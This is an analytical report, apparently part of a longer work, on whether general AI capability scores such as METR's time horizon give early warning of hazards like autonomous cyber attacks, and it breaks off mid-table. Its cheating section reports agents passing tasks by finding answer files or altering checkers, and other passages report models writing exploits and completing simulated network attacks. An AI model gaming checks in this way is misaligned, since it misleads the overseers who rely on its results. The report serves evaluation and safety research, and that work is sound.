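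METR acknowledged weaknesses in the protocol. It wrote that human hours are not a great measure of how difficult tasks are for models or of abilities relevant to risk, and that nobody had yet checked whether the score matched experts' best guesses about which models were dangerous. METR offered reassurance only for scores below one hour.

### Tool and computer use

Neither METR score separates tool use from other skills. An agent may fail a ten-hour task because it planned badly or because it mistyped a command it needed.

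Two benchmarks test tool use more directly. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job, such as compiling a program or setting up a server, and then runs tests on the result. METR's agents already do similar work, so Terminal-Bench mainly measures the same kind of skill across a wider range of jobs. OSWorld, since succeeded by OSWorld 2.0, gives the agent a graphical desktop, which it sees in screenshots and operates by mouse and keyboard. This tests the ability to use interfaces made for people, which command-line benchmarks can miss. Renting a server or passing a bank's identity check usually requires filling in web forms, and a model that programs very well may still make mistakes there, such as clicking the wrong button.

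Both benchmarks are scored by the percentage of tasks passed, which cannot be converted into a time horizon in hours. A score could rise from 60% to 80% because the model completes longer tasks, or only because it reads screenshots better. The scores are most useful alongside a time horizon, to help explain changes in it. If the horizon stops rising while the desktop score is low, tool use may be the limiting skill, and a new interface could quickly make the model much more capable.

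Marcus suspects that much of the recent gain comes from code interpreters, automatic checking and better scaffolding, and less from larger models. A score measures the model and its scaffold together, so a hazard warning depends less on where the gain came from than on whether an attacker could give the model the same tools.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of tool-based work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working inside the company succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models.

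### Running out of hard tasks

A ceiling effect is the loss of information when a model passes nearly all the tasks in a test. It usually makes scores bunch together near the top, but it makes time-horizon estimates spread out. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's fitted success rate drops to one half. Estimating it requires failures on long tasks, and without them the data don't limit how high the estimate can go.

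METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, so the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on individual tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved it from about 14.5 hours, the figure he had in mind then, to 8 or 20. By May, only five of the 228 tasks were as long as METR's 16-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

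The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a ratio of 6.5. That is 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The alarm at 8 hours was supposed to give eight months' notice of the harm that requires 32 hours. But a planner could not tell from this measurement whether models had only just passed the alarm, with nearly eight months remaining (if the true horizon was 8.5 hours), or had passed the danger level three months earlier (if it was 55 hours).

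Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can also leave their jobs for a month to attempt one. The tasks METR added in November 2026 extend the range, but METR had to rely on estimates of how long they would take people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Setting an alarm level well below the length of the longest properly timed task avoids most of these problems.

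### Cheating

An agent can pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the answer file or altering the program that checks the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such runs in the records, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide how to score them.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 18 months at a four-month doubling time. That gap is wider than the interval for Mythos Preview.

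Counting a run as a failure because the agent cheated may be too harsh, since the agent might have done the work if the shortcut had been closed. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it never did. Leaving such runs out biases the sample toward tasks that are hard to cheat on. The best choice also depends on how the score will be used. A company that uses an agent to write software wants cheating to count as failure. Someone worried about agents breaking into computer systems has reason to look at the cheating itself, because finding a hole in a guarded test environment is close to the skill they fear. A single time horizon can't serve both purposes, so people who set an alarm rule need to decide how to score cheating before they see the result.

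### Set-up and human timings

METR's 2024 protocol has a good practical test of whether evaluators have drawn out a model's ability, which is whether another team could rapidly and predictably do better on the same tasks. The January move to new testing software gave some idea of how much an ordinary change of scaffold matters. On the old tasks, the horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6 for GPT-4o and from 94 to 78 for OpenAI's o3, but rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When METR ran three models on the enlarged suite with both the old and new software, the differences nearly vanished. Two competent set-ups therefore give horizons that differ by less than a factor of two. This is little guide to what a determined attacker might get out of a model with months of work, and new scaffolding had a far larger effect on GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier example.

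Human completion times are also uncertain, but METR's analysis treats them as exact and leaves out people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for both problems in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

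That is encouraging for an alarm, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the number of doublings between the alarm and the requirement, as long as both come from the same kind of measurement. But ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate. The available data cannot test this.

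### Whether the hours describe real work

The harder dispute is over how much evidence a 12-hour horizon provides about 12 hours of actual work. Witkin argues that it provides almost none. He points out that the engineers who supplied the times came mainly through METR's professional network, that there were about three successful attempts per task, and that METR paid the engineers by the hour, which gave them a reason to be slow. However, METR also paid bonuses for speed. Witkin estimates that about a third of the software tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

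His best evidence concerns what METR calls messiness. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work harder, such as competing with others, a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, when the best time horizon was about an hour, so the 30% figure is out of date. The difference between clean and messy work is less out of date. METR agrees that agents do worse on messier tasks, and reports that they do much worse when people judge the whole result and not only what a program can check.

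For the November report, METR tested this directly on work that takes judgement. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same report found that horizons were still growing exponentially on tasks a program can check.

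Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures on internal work at OpenAI and Google in November 2026 to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because this task length rose much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than expected from the chart.

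Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field could be up to ten times faster, and adjusting for the full factor of ten leaves a gap of a factor of three or four. The comparison is also indirect, since Naam's figures for METR's scale come from converting a general capability index into hours, at levels where METR's own suite no longer gave reliable measurements.

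Whether real-world progress looks slow depends partly on the success rate used to measure it. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's formula is applied to these rates, with each band represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough, because two bands are too few to test how well the curve fits, but it suggests that agents began to manage long tasks much faster than they became dependable on short ones. Naam's slow trend is the relevant one for a manager deciding what to delegate, but the faster trend matters more for misuse, where a person can discard the failures and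 keep the successes.

The realism gap also affects the lead time. An evaluator who takes the alarm horizon from METR's clean tasks but the required horizon from accounts of real attacks is comparing hours of work that differ in difficulty. If the real work is 33 times harder than its length suggests, the horizon must double five more times, and an alarm meant to give eight months' notice gives more than two years. People might well have stopped heeding the alarm by the time the hazard arrives. The correction will differ between hazards, since some kinds of work give faster feedback than others. An intruder learns immediately whether a password worked, much as METR's agents learn whether their code runs, while a researcher choosing what to study next may wait months to learn whether the choice was good.

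## Checking whether general scores track hazard tests across models

A time horizon can warn of a hazard only if models with longer horizons also tend to do better at the hazardous work. The obvious check is to see, across many models, whether those that score high on a general test also score high on a hazard test. They usually do, but often for a reason that gives little support for using general scores as a warning.

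### Two scores that rise together

The table shows four invented models that came out at equal intervals.

| Model | General score | Hazard score | General score minus trend | Hazard score minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 | 0.95 | +0.1 | −0.05 |
| Second | 1.9 | 2.15 | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| Third | 2.9 | 2.85 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 4.05 | +0.1 | +0.05 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. But both scores rise by about one point per release, and the best-fit straight line for each gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four models. The last two columns show what remains after subtracting that trend, and their correlation is zero. Each of the first two models is above trend on one test and below it on the other, while each of the last two is on the same side of the trend on both tests, so the two pairs cancel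 out exactly in the correlation.

A partial correlation does the subtraction in one step. If G is the general score, H the hazard score and T the release date, then:

r(G,H given T) = (r(G,H) − r(G,T) × r(H,T)) / √((1 − r(G,T)²) × (1 − r(H,T)²))

Here the general score G has a correlation of 0.996 with the date, and the hazard score H has a correlation of 0.995 with it. The product of these correlations equals the correlation between G and H, 0.991, so the numerator is zero. Anything else that rose steadily over the same releases would correlate with the hazard score about as well.

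The trend is real progress, and an alarm should register rising danger, but evaluators could predict that rise from the date alone. Suppose the trend predicts a score of 5 on both tests for a fifth model, but it scores 6 on the general one. If deviations from the trend on the two tests are unrelated, the best guess for its hazard score is still 5. If models that beat the trend on one test beat it by as much on the other, the best guess is 6, and the general score gives evaluators information that the date does not.

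This test needs many models. With ten, the correlation left after removing the trend must be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 30, above about 0.37. Few models are at the frontier at any time, so evaluators usually add weaker ones. Model size then becomes another shared cause of general and hazard scores, because a large model outscores a small one from the same month on almost every test.

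### Combining many tests

A dozen tests make 66 pairs, so researchers usually condense the scores before comparing them. They put every test on the same scale and look for the weighted sum of scores that spreads the models out the most, called the first principal component. If it accounts for 80% of the variance, 80% of the spread in the models' scores lies along that one dimension. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining spread. Factor analysis is a related method for trying to separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each.

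A large first principal component doesn't prove that a single ability underlies the tests. With two tests, its share of the variance is (1 + r)/2, where r is their correlation. For the four invented models, this share is 99.6%, but removing the trend lowers it to 50%, the minimum for two tests.

### Early evidence on hazardous knowledge and agents

The most direct comparison with hazard tests comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of which safety benchmarks merely measure general ability. It ranked 26 chat models by the first principal component of their scores on 12 general benchmarks, then compared that ranking with their ranking on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The rank correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper reports them as negative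 because it scores wrong answers as safer.) For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

In 2024, a general score predicted how models ranked on hazardous knowledge about as well as one entrance exam predicts how students rank on another. However, the models ranged from half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Training compute correlated with the biology score at 0.91, slightly better than the general score did, so an evaluator could have produced much the same ranking from compute alone, without running any of the 12 benchmarks. The general benchmarks also tested knowledge and reasoning, not agentic skill, so the result supports using a broad score as a guide to hazardous knowledge but does not cover autonomy.

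Models with higher general scores also did not have better safeguards. Ren and colleagues found that general ability correlated negatively (between −0.28 and −0.43) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak relation between a model's general rating and its propensity to use dangerous tools. Evaluators therefore have to study safeguards and propensity separately from general ability.

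Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested whether ordinary benchmarks predict agentic skill in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Across 77 open models from 21 families, the first principal component of benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. They then held out the top tenth of a set of instruction-tuned models and used the weaker models' results to predict how the held-out ones would perform as agents. The predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were accurate, and a programming benchmark contributed heavily to them. This suggests that agentic skill was not separate from what ordinary tests measured. But each agent benchmark had only one or two held-out models, and the agents of that period were far below human level on realistic work.

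Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, came closer to testing a warning, because they fitted their curves on older models and checked them on newer ones. They used 38 models and six benchmarks, and left the benchmark being predicted out of the general score. In this sample, the general score predicted results better than release date did, with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points compared with 14.6. Some of that advantage probably came from differences in model size, since predicting from training computation gave an error of 10.2 points.

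They then forecast scores on two tests relevant to hazards, Cybench for cybersecurity and RE-Bench for machine-learning research. They used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which rises when people prefer its answers to those of other models, and used that rating to predict its test score. For January 2026, they forecast 55% on Cybench with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best public scaffolds. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach the human expert level around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for planning safeguards.

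Elicitation was another source of error. On a software benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the study's scaffold and 62% with the best public one. A general rating of the model can't capture this difference, because both scaffolds used the same model.

### The general factor in newer models

The dominant component still appears in data that include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The range of tests has changed, and so has the shared cause that researchers have to control for. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, worked with open models and treated size as the common cause. Most leading companies no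 longer publish the size of their models, so newer studies use release date instead.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks. Some configurations were the same model at different effort settings. Four of the benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, imitate professional or agentic work. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance, and the four work-like benchmarks did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

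Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop, so the date trend could account for much of the factor's share or none of it.

In a more informative test from the same study, Zhu hid one work-like benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores. Release timing and model scale explained 46% of the variation between models, while the average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%. Models that scored higher than expected for their release date on the other benchmarks therefore tended to do so on the hidden one too, which is the pattern required for early warning. However, the 11 predictors included other work-like benchmarks, so some of the gain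 may come from tests that closely resemble the hidden one. None of the 12 benchmarks is a hazard test, and hiding all four work-like benchmarks at once would have better simulated predicting an unfamiliar hazard.

Some evidence suggests that models' abilities are becoming less correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by release date and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for those released after September 2024. If that continued, a general score would predict other scores less well. But the last period contains only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample still has one dominant factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, which critiques such studies, argues that they disagree over whether there are three factors or one because they use different tests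 and models. Comparing shares of variance across studies is therefore a poor way to measure change over time.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a second component in benchmark scores, weaker than general capability. Agentic tasks counted positively towards it, and tests of vision and advanced maths counted negatively. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the lowest. The component was only borderline significant, but it suggests that two models with the same overall score can differ in agentic skill because their developers had different priorities.

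Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world a general score tracks a hazard only while developers' spending raises both. If a company removed virology from its training data, its models' general scores could rise while their scores on biological weapons tests stayed flat. If a company trained heavily on security work, its models' cyber ability could improve faster than their general scores.

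Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view and suggests testing it with an unusual benchmark that models were not trained on. Institutes' confidential hazard tests are fairly close to such a benchmark. An institute with scores for 30 or more models could remove the effects of release date and model size from the general and hazard scores, then publish the remaining correlation without revealing any test questions.

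### Similar growth, different levels

Another approach, which METR has also used, is to measure time horizons in several fields and compare their lengths and growth rates. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of tasks and found a doubling time of about five months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research later estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024. The AI Security Institute obtained between 4.1 and 5.0 months for models before Claude Mythos Preview, depending on which model it left out, and interprets METR's software results as a doubling time of 4.2 months.

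The levels differ much more than the rates. In July 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on cyber tasks of only six minutes, while METR's software horizon for OpenAI's o3 was about an hour and a half, or about 15 times as long. Lyptus estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about three hours on cyber tasks, compared with METR's estimate of 12 hours on software. The ratio may have fallen from 15 to four because cyber ability caught up, but the two cyber studies also used different tasks, which could explain much of the change.

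If the ratio between the software and cyber horizons were stable, an evaluator could use it to convert one into the other. With a ratio of four, a model that passes an 8-hour alarm on software would have a cyber horizon of two hours. If a harm required a 32-hour cyber horizon, the alarm would come four doublings ahead of it. An evaluator who treated the scales as the same would expect only two. But an evaluator can't tell from matching growth rates whether the ratio will hold for the next model. Two horizons could double at the same pace without being otherwise related, just as the scores of the four invented models rose together.

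Task length can also become a poor guide to difficulty when the type of work changes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compares how long skilled people take on graphical desktop tasks with the scores of five models. Agents put more effort into tasks that take people longer, but their success did not closely track human time. For example, an agent that sees only occasional screenshots may fail to close a moving pop-up, which a person does without thinking. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends in software time horizons apply only partly to general computer use.

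### A broad index as a rival indicator

An evaluator who wants one number could track general capability instead of agentic skill. The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best fit this equation:

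score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Models don't all need to take the same tests, because results on overlapping benchmarks link them. When models reach the ceiling of one benchmark, harder ones can extend the scale, which is an advantage over a single suite that runs out of long tasks.

The index and the time horizon agree closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a line on about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The fitted line gives the horizon in minutes as e^(3.69C − 4.58). Here it is applied to five models, next to METR's values:

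| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| OpenAI o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3.6 hours |

Most of this agreement comes from comparing old models with much newer ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives METR's horizons as an example, because they cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart rank similarly on almost any test. Comparing o1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more useful because they came out less than three months apart. On the broad index, o1 scores slightly higher, but Claude's METR horizon is 50% longer. This fits Epoch AI's second component, which shows Claude models to be unusually strong at agentic work. The difference could also be chance,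 since METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts at about 30 minutes and includes the 37 minutes that the formula gives.

The formula can also convert an alarm level from a time horizon to a capability score. An alarm set at 8 hours corresponds to a score of about 2.91. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models gain 0.55 a year, so the frontier would be expected to rise from GPT-5's 2.65 to the alarm level in about six months, by February 2026. METR's measured horizon did pass 8 hours that month, with Claude Opus 4.6. The forecast was accurate, but extending METR's own trend, with the horizon doubling every four months, would have been off by only about a month.

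Agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that the index, METR's horizon and a maths index all began rising faster, apparently because of reasoning models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people build benchmarks in response to the models they have, so the acceleration in both the index and the horizon could be an artefact of how people measure. If so, both would be wrong in the same way, and an evaluator who treated them as independent warnings would be overconfident.

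The index may still track different hazards from an agentic score. Graduate-level science questions carry the largest weight in Epoch AI's first component, whereas METR's tasks are mainly software work. A model that learned a lot of biology without becoming a better agent would therefore improve more on the index than on the horizon. This may have happened around the start of 2024, when models outscored biology PhD holders on the AI Security Institute's questions but could hardly ever complete hour-long software tasks. Ren and colleagues' results also suggest this difference, since their broad score closely tracked knowledge of biology and chemistry. Judging by test content, the horizon is better suited to harms in which the model must act alone, because it measures sustained work directly.

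The contents of broad indices change. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the addition of 22 tests to its benchmark collection, some of them in cybersecurity. Seven of the latest additions also feed Epoch's index. Anyone comparing the index with a cyber test first needs to check that the test isn't one of its inputs, or the test will be partly correlated with itself. Outsiders can't easily check this for the version of the index that Anthropic now publishes, because it also draws on internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

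A single scale also rests on the assumption that the same tasks are hard for every model. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four skill axes, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI. Separate axes would let an evaluator check whether biology test scores track a model's knowledge and network attack scores track its agentic skill. The most useful models for that comparison are those released at about the same time that rank differently on knowledge and agentic skill, as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appear to.

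## Checking whether the warning came first for cyber attacks

Both the warning and the danger are easier to date for cyber attacks than for other hazards, because evaluators have tested many of the same models on ordinary software work, short security exercises, simulated company networks and real flaws in widely used programs. Cyber attacks are also a favourable case for a general indicator, because breaking into computers is largely software work. If the software time horizon gives no useful warning of cyber attacks, it is unlikely to do better for hazards that are less like METR's tasks.

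### Growth rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures an 80% time horizon on short security exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed experts on over a third of the exercises and estimated the times for the rest. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, to keep results for old and new models comparable.

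In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models since late 2024. Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then scored well above both trends, and AISI does not know whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research's 50% cyber horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI reads METR's software results as showing a doubling time of 4.2 months.

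Until spring 2026, then, cyber skill grew about as fast as software skill or a little more slowly. That doesn't settle which came first, because growth rates only determine how an existing gap changes. If the software horizon reaches some length H0 a known number of months before the cyber horizon does, then at a longer length H:

lead at H = lead at H0 + (cyber doubling time − software doubling time) × log2(H ÷ H0)

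Suppose software's lead over cyber is six months at a task length of 3.2 hours. With Lyptus's doubling times of 5.7 months for cyber and 4.2 months for software, the lead grows to 11 months at 32 hours. If the cyber horizon began to double every three months instead, the lead at 32 hours would be only two months.

### A lead of about six months

The six months in that example are the time between AI models reaching a horizon of about three hours on software tasks and reaching it on offensive security tasks. METR put GPT-5's software horizon at 3.6 hours in August 2025. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a digest of a newsletter on AI research, reports that Lyptus found offensive security horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026.

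Results for a single model are similar. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% cyber horizon at 16 minutes. Assuming a slope of β = 1 in METR's formula, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. METR's software horizon for the same model was 122 or 164 minutes, depending on the testing software, which puts software ahead by about one doubling, or four to six months. But if success falls more gradually with task length (β = 0.7), the lead shrinks to about two months at most.

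The size of the token budget matters even more. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's cyber horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The first model to reach 10.5 hours on METR's software tasks was Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as GPT-5.3 Codex, so the lead on that comparison is zero. A fair estimate would require testing the same model with the same budget on both kinds of task. The AI Security Institute has since reported that raising token limits also changes how fast the frontier appears to advance.

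Differences in how fast the human experts worked could also create or remove the whole gap. If Lyptus's ten security professionals were twice as fast as METR's engineers on work of equal difficulty, the cyber horizon in METR's terms would be twice as long, and a lead of six months would almost disappear. The six-minute cyber horizon of July 2025 implied a lead of more than a year, because METR's software horizon had reached six minutes with GPT-4o in spring 2024. A similar difference in human speed probably affected that estimate. Sean Peters, who wrote *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, accepted in a discussion of the paper that the human times he had relied on were hard to compare with other completion times. He thought they might explain much of why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

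Six months is therefore a reasonable central guess for the lead, but the evidence also fits a lead of zero or of a year. This lead is also measured against exercises rather than real attacks. AISI warns that its short tasks cover only some of the abilities an attacker needs, and a three-hour exercise has no fixed relation to the point at which attacks become dangerous. A better check would start from a particular dangerous ability and look at what the software horizon was before that ability appeared.

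### The jump in exploit writing

One such ability appeared abruptly in spring 2026. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program, and writing one is harder than finding the flaw. In March, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this was no longer true of the company's newest model, Mythos Preview. They had asked models to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more.

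Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what the training included. If it's true, this is where a general indicator should work best, because the same improvements would raise both general and cyber scores. Yet METR's estimate of the time horizon on software tasks rose only from about 12 hours to "at least 16".

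Other tests of the same two models gave results between these extremes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 repaired flaws in widely used software, with two hours per flaw. AISI ran both models through The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

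| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software horizon | 12 hours | at least 16 hours | at least 1.3 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | 16 | 22 | 1.4 |
| ExploitGym flaws exploited as intended | 15 | 157 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 | 90 |

Part of the difference comes from scoring. The two exploit tests count only complete successes, so when an exploit takes many steps, a moderate improvement at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. If an exploit takes ten steps that must all succeed, and each model made 500 attempts, Opus 4.6's two successes imply a 58% chance of success at each step, since 0.58 to the tenth power is about 0.4%. Mythos Preview's 181 successes imply a 90% chance. Raising the chance at each step from 58% to 90% therefore raises the overall success rate about 90-fold.

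The same arithmetic suggests that the software horizon should have grown more than it did. If a model's chance of success at each step of ordinary software work also rose from 58% to 90%, the number of steps it could complete half the time would grow more than fivefold, and a 12-hour horizon would become about 65 hours. METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview extends to 55 hours, so most of that increase could have occurred.

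General skill may therefore have jumped without METR's suite being able to measure it, or cyber skill may have grown faster than general skill. Some evidence supports the second possibility. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's software results, the doubling time shortened only from 4.2 months to 4, whereas the model far exceeded AISI's own cyber trend. But AISI's exercises were also too easy by then, since Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones on every attempt, even with the token limit. The practical result for an alarm is the same either way, because a general improvement can produce a hazard without producing a general score that anyone can interpret.

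The exploit tests gave even less warning than the software horizon. In February and March, the success rate on exploit writing was still near zero. METR's horizon had meanwhile doubled in two months, since Lee notes that Opus 4.6's 12 hours was twice the figure for GPT-5.2. The horizon therefore gave more reason for concern than the exploit tests did, which supports the floor-effect argument for a general indicator.

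### Graded exploit tests

A hazard test can keep weaker models from all scoring near zero by giving credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, by Cheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, does this for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It divides exploit writing into 16 abilities in five tiers, and a program checks for each ability. They report that every model they tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onward made progress in the middle tiers. Mythos Preview reached the top tier, full control of the engine's process, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that tier on any flaw with the standard set-up.

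Nobody could have used the apparent two-month warning from Opus 4.6's progress in the middle tiers, because ExploitBench appeared only after Mythos Preview. Anthropic did have its own graded test at the time, which ran models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and sorted the resulting crashes into five tiers of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest tiers often and the third tier once. Mythos Preview then reached the fifth tier on ten programs. One third-tier crash in roughly 7,000 runs is a weak signal, so partial credit gives useful notice only if models reach the middle tiers regularly before they reach the top.

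An open-ended scale worked better in one narrower field. Anthropic and its collaborators had models attack copies of smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency, and added up the simulated money they stole. The total had doubled every 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months since. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-highest model, continuing a steep trend that Anthropic had published the year before. But the updated test has only 12 contracts, so a few that hold a lot of money can account for most of the total.

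### What the attack range showed beforehand

The Last Ones is closer to the harm that people worry about, since a model must start from a first foothold and take over a whole network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, so a run that stops halfway still earns a score. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run.

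Opus 4.6, from February's generation of models, completed 16 steps on average, and none of its ten runs reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, the first complete attacks on this range. The last result before full success was therefore an average of half the steps, which most people would have taken to mean that the model still had a long way to go.

The averages hide the difference between complete and failed runs. Mythos Preview's ten runs total about 220 steps, including 96 from the three complete runs. The seven failures therefore averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6. The newer model mostly stopped around the same steps as Opus 4.6, but when it got past them, it completed the attack. An evaluator who extrapolated the average linearly to 32 steps would have expected the first complete attack much later.

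Ten runs are also too few to rule out that Opus 4.6 could already finish the attack. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row in 35% of such tests, and one that succeeds 26% of the time will do so in about 5%. Results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, support this reading. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls on AI, reports that it averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Complete attacks seem to begin when a model averages about half the steps, so that average would be a sensible place for an alarm on this range.

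The first complete attack supplies a date against which to test alarms on the software horizon. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, which gives these lead times:

| Alarm level on METR's software horizon | First model to reach it | Lead before the first complete attack |
|---|---|---|
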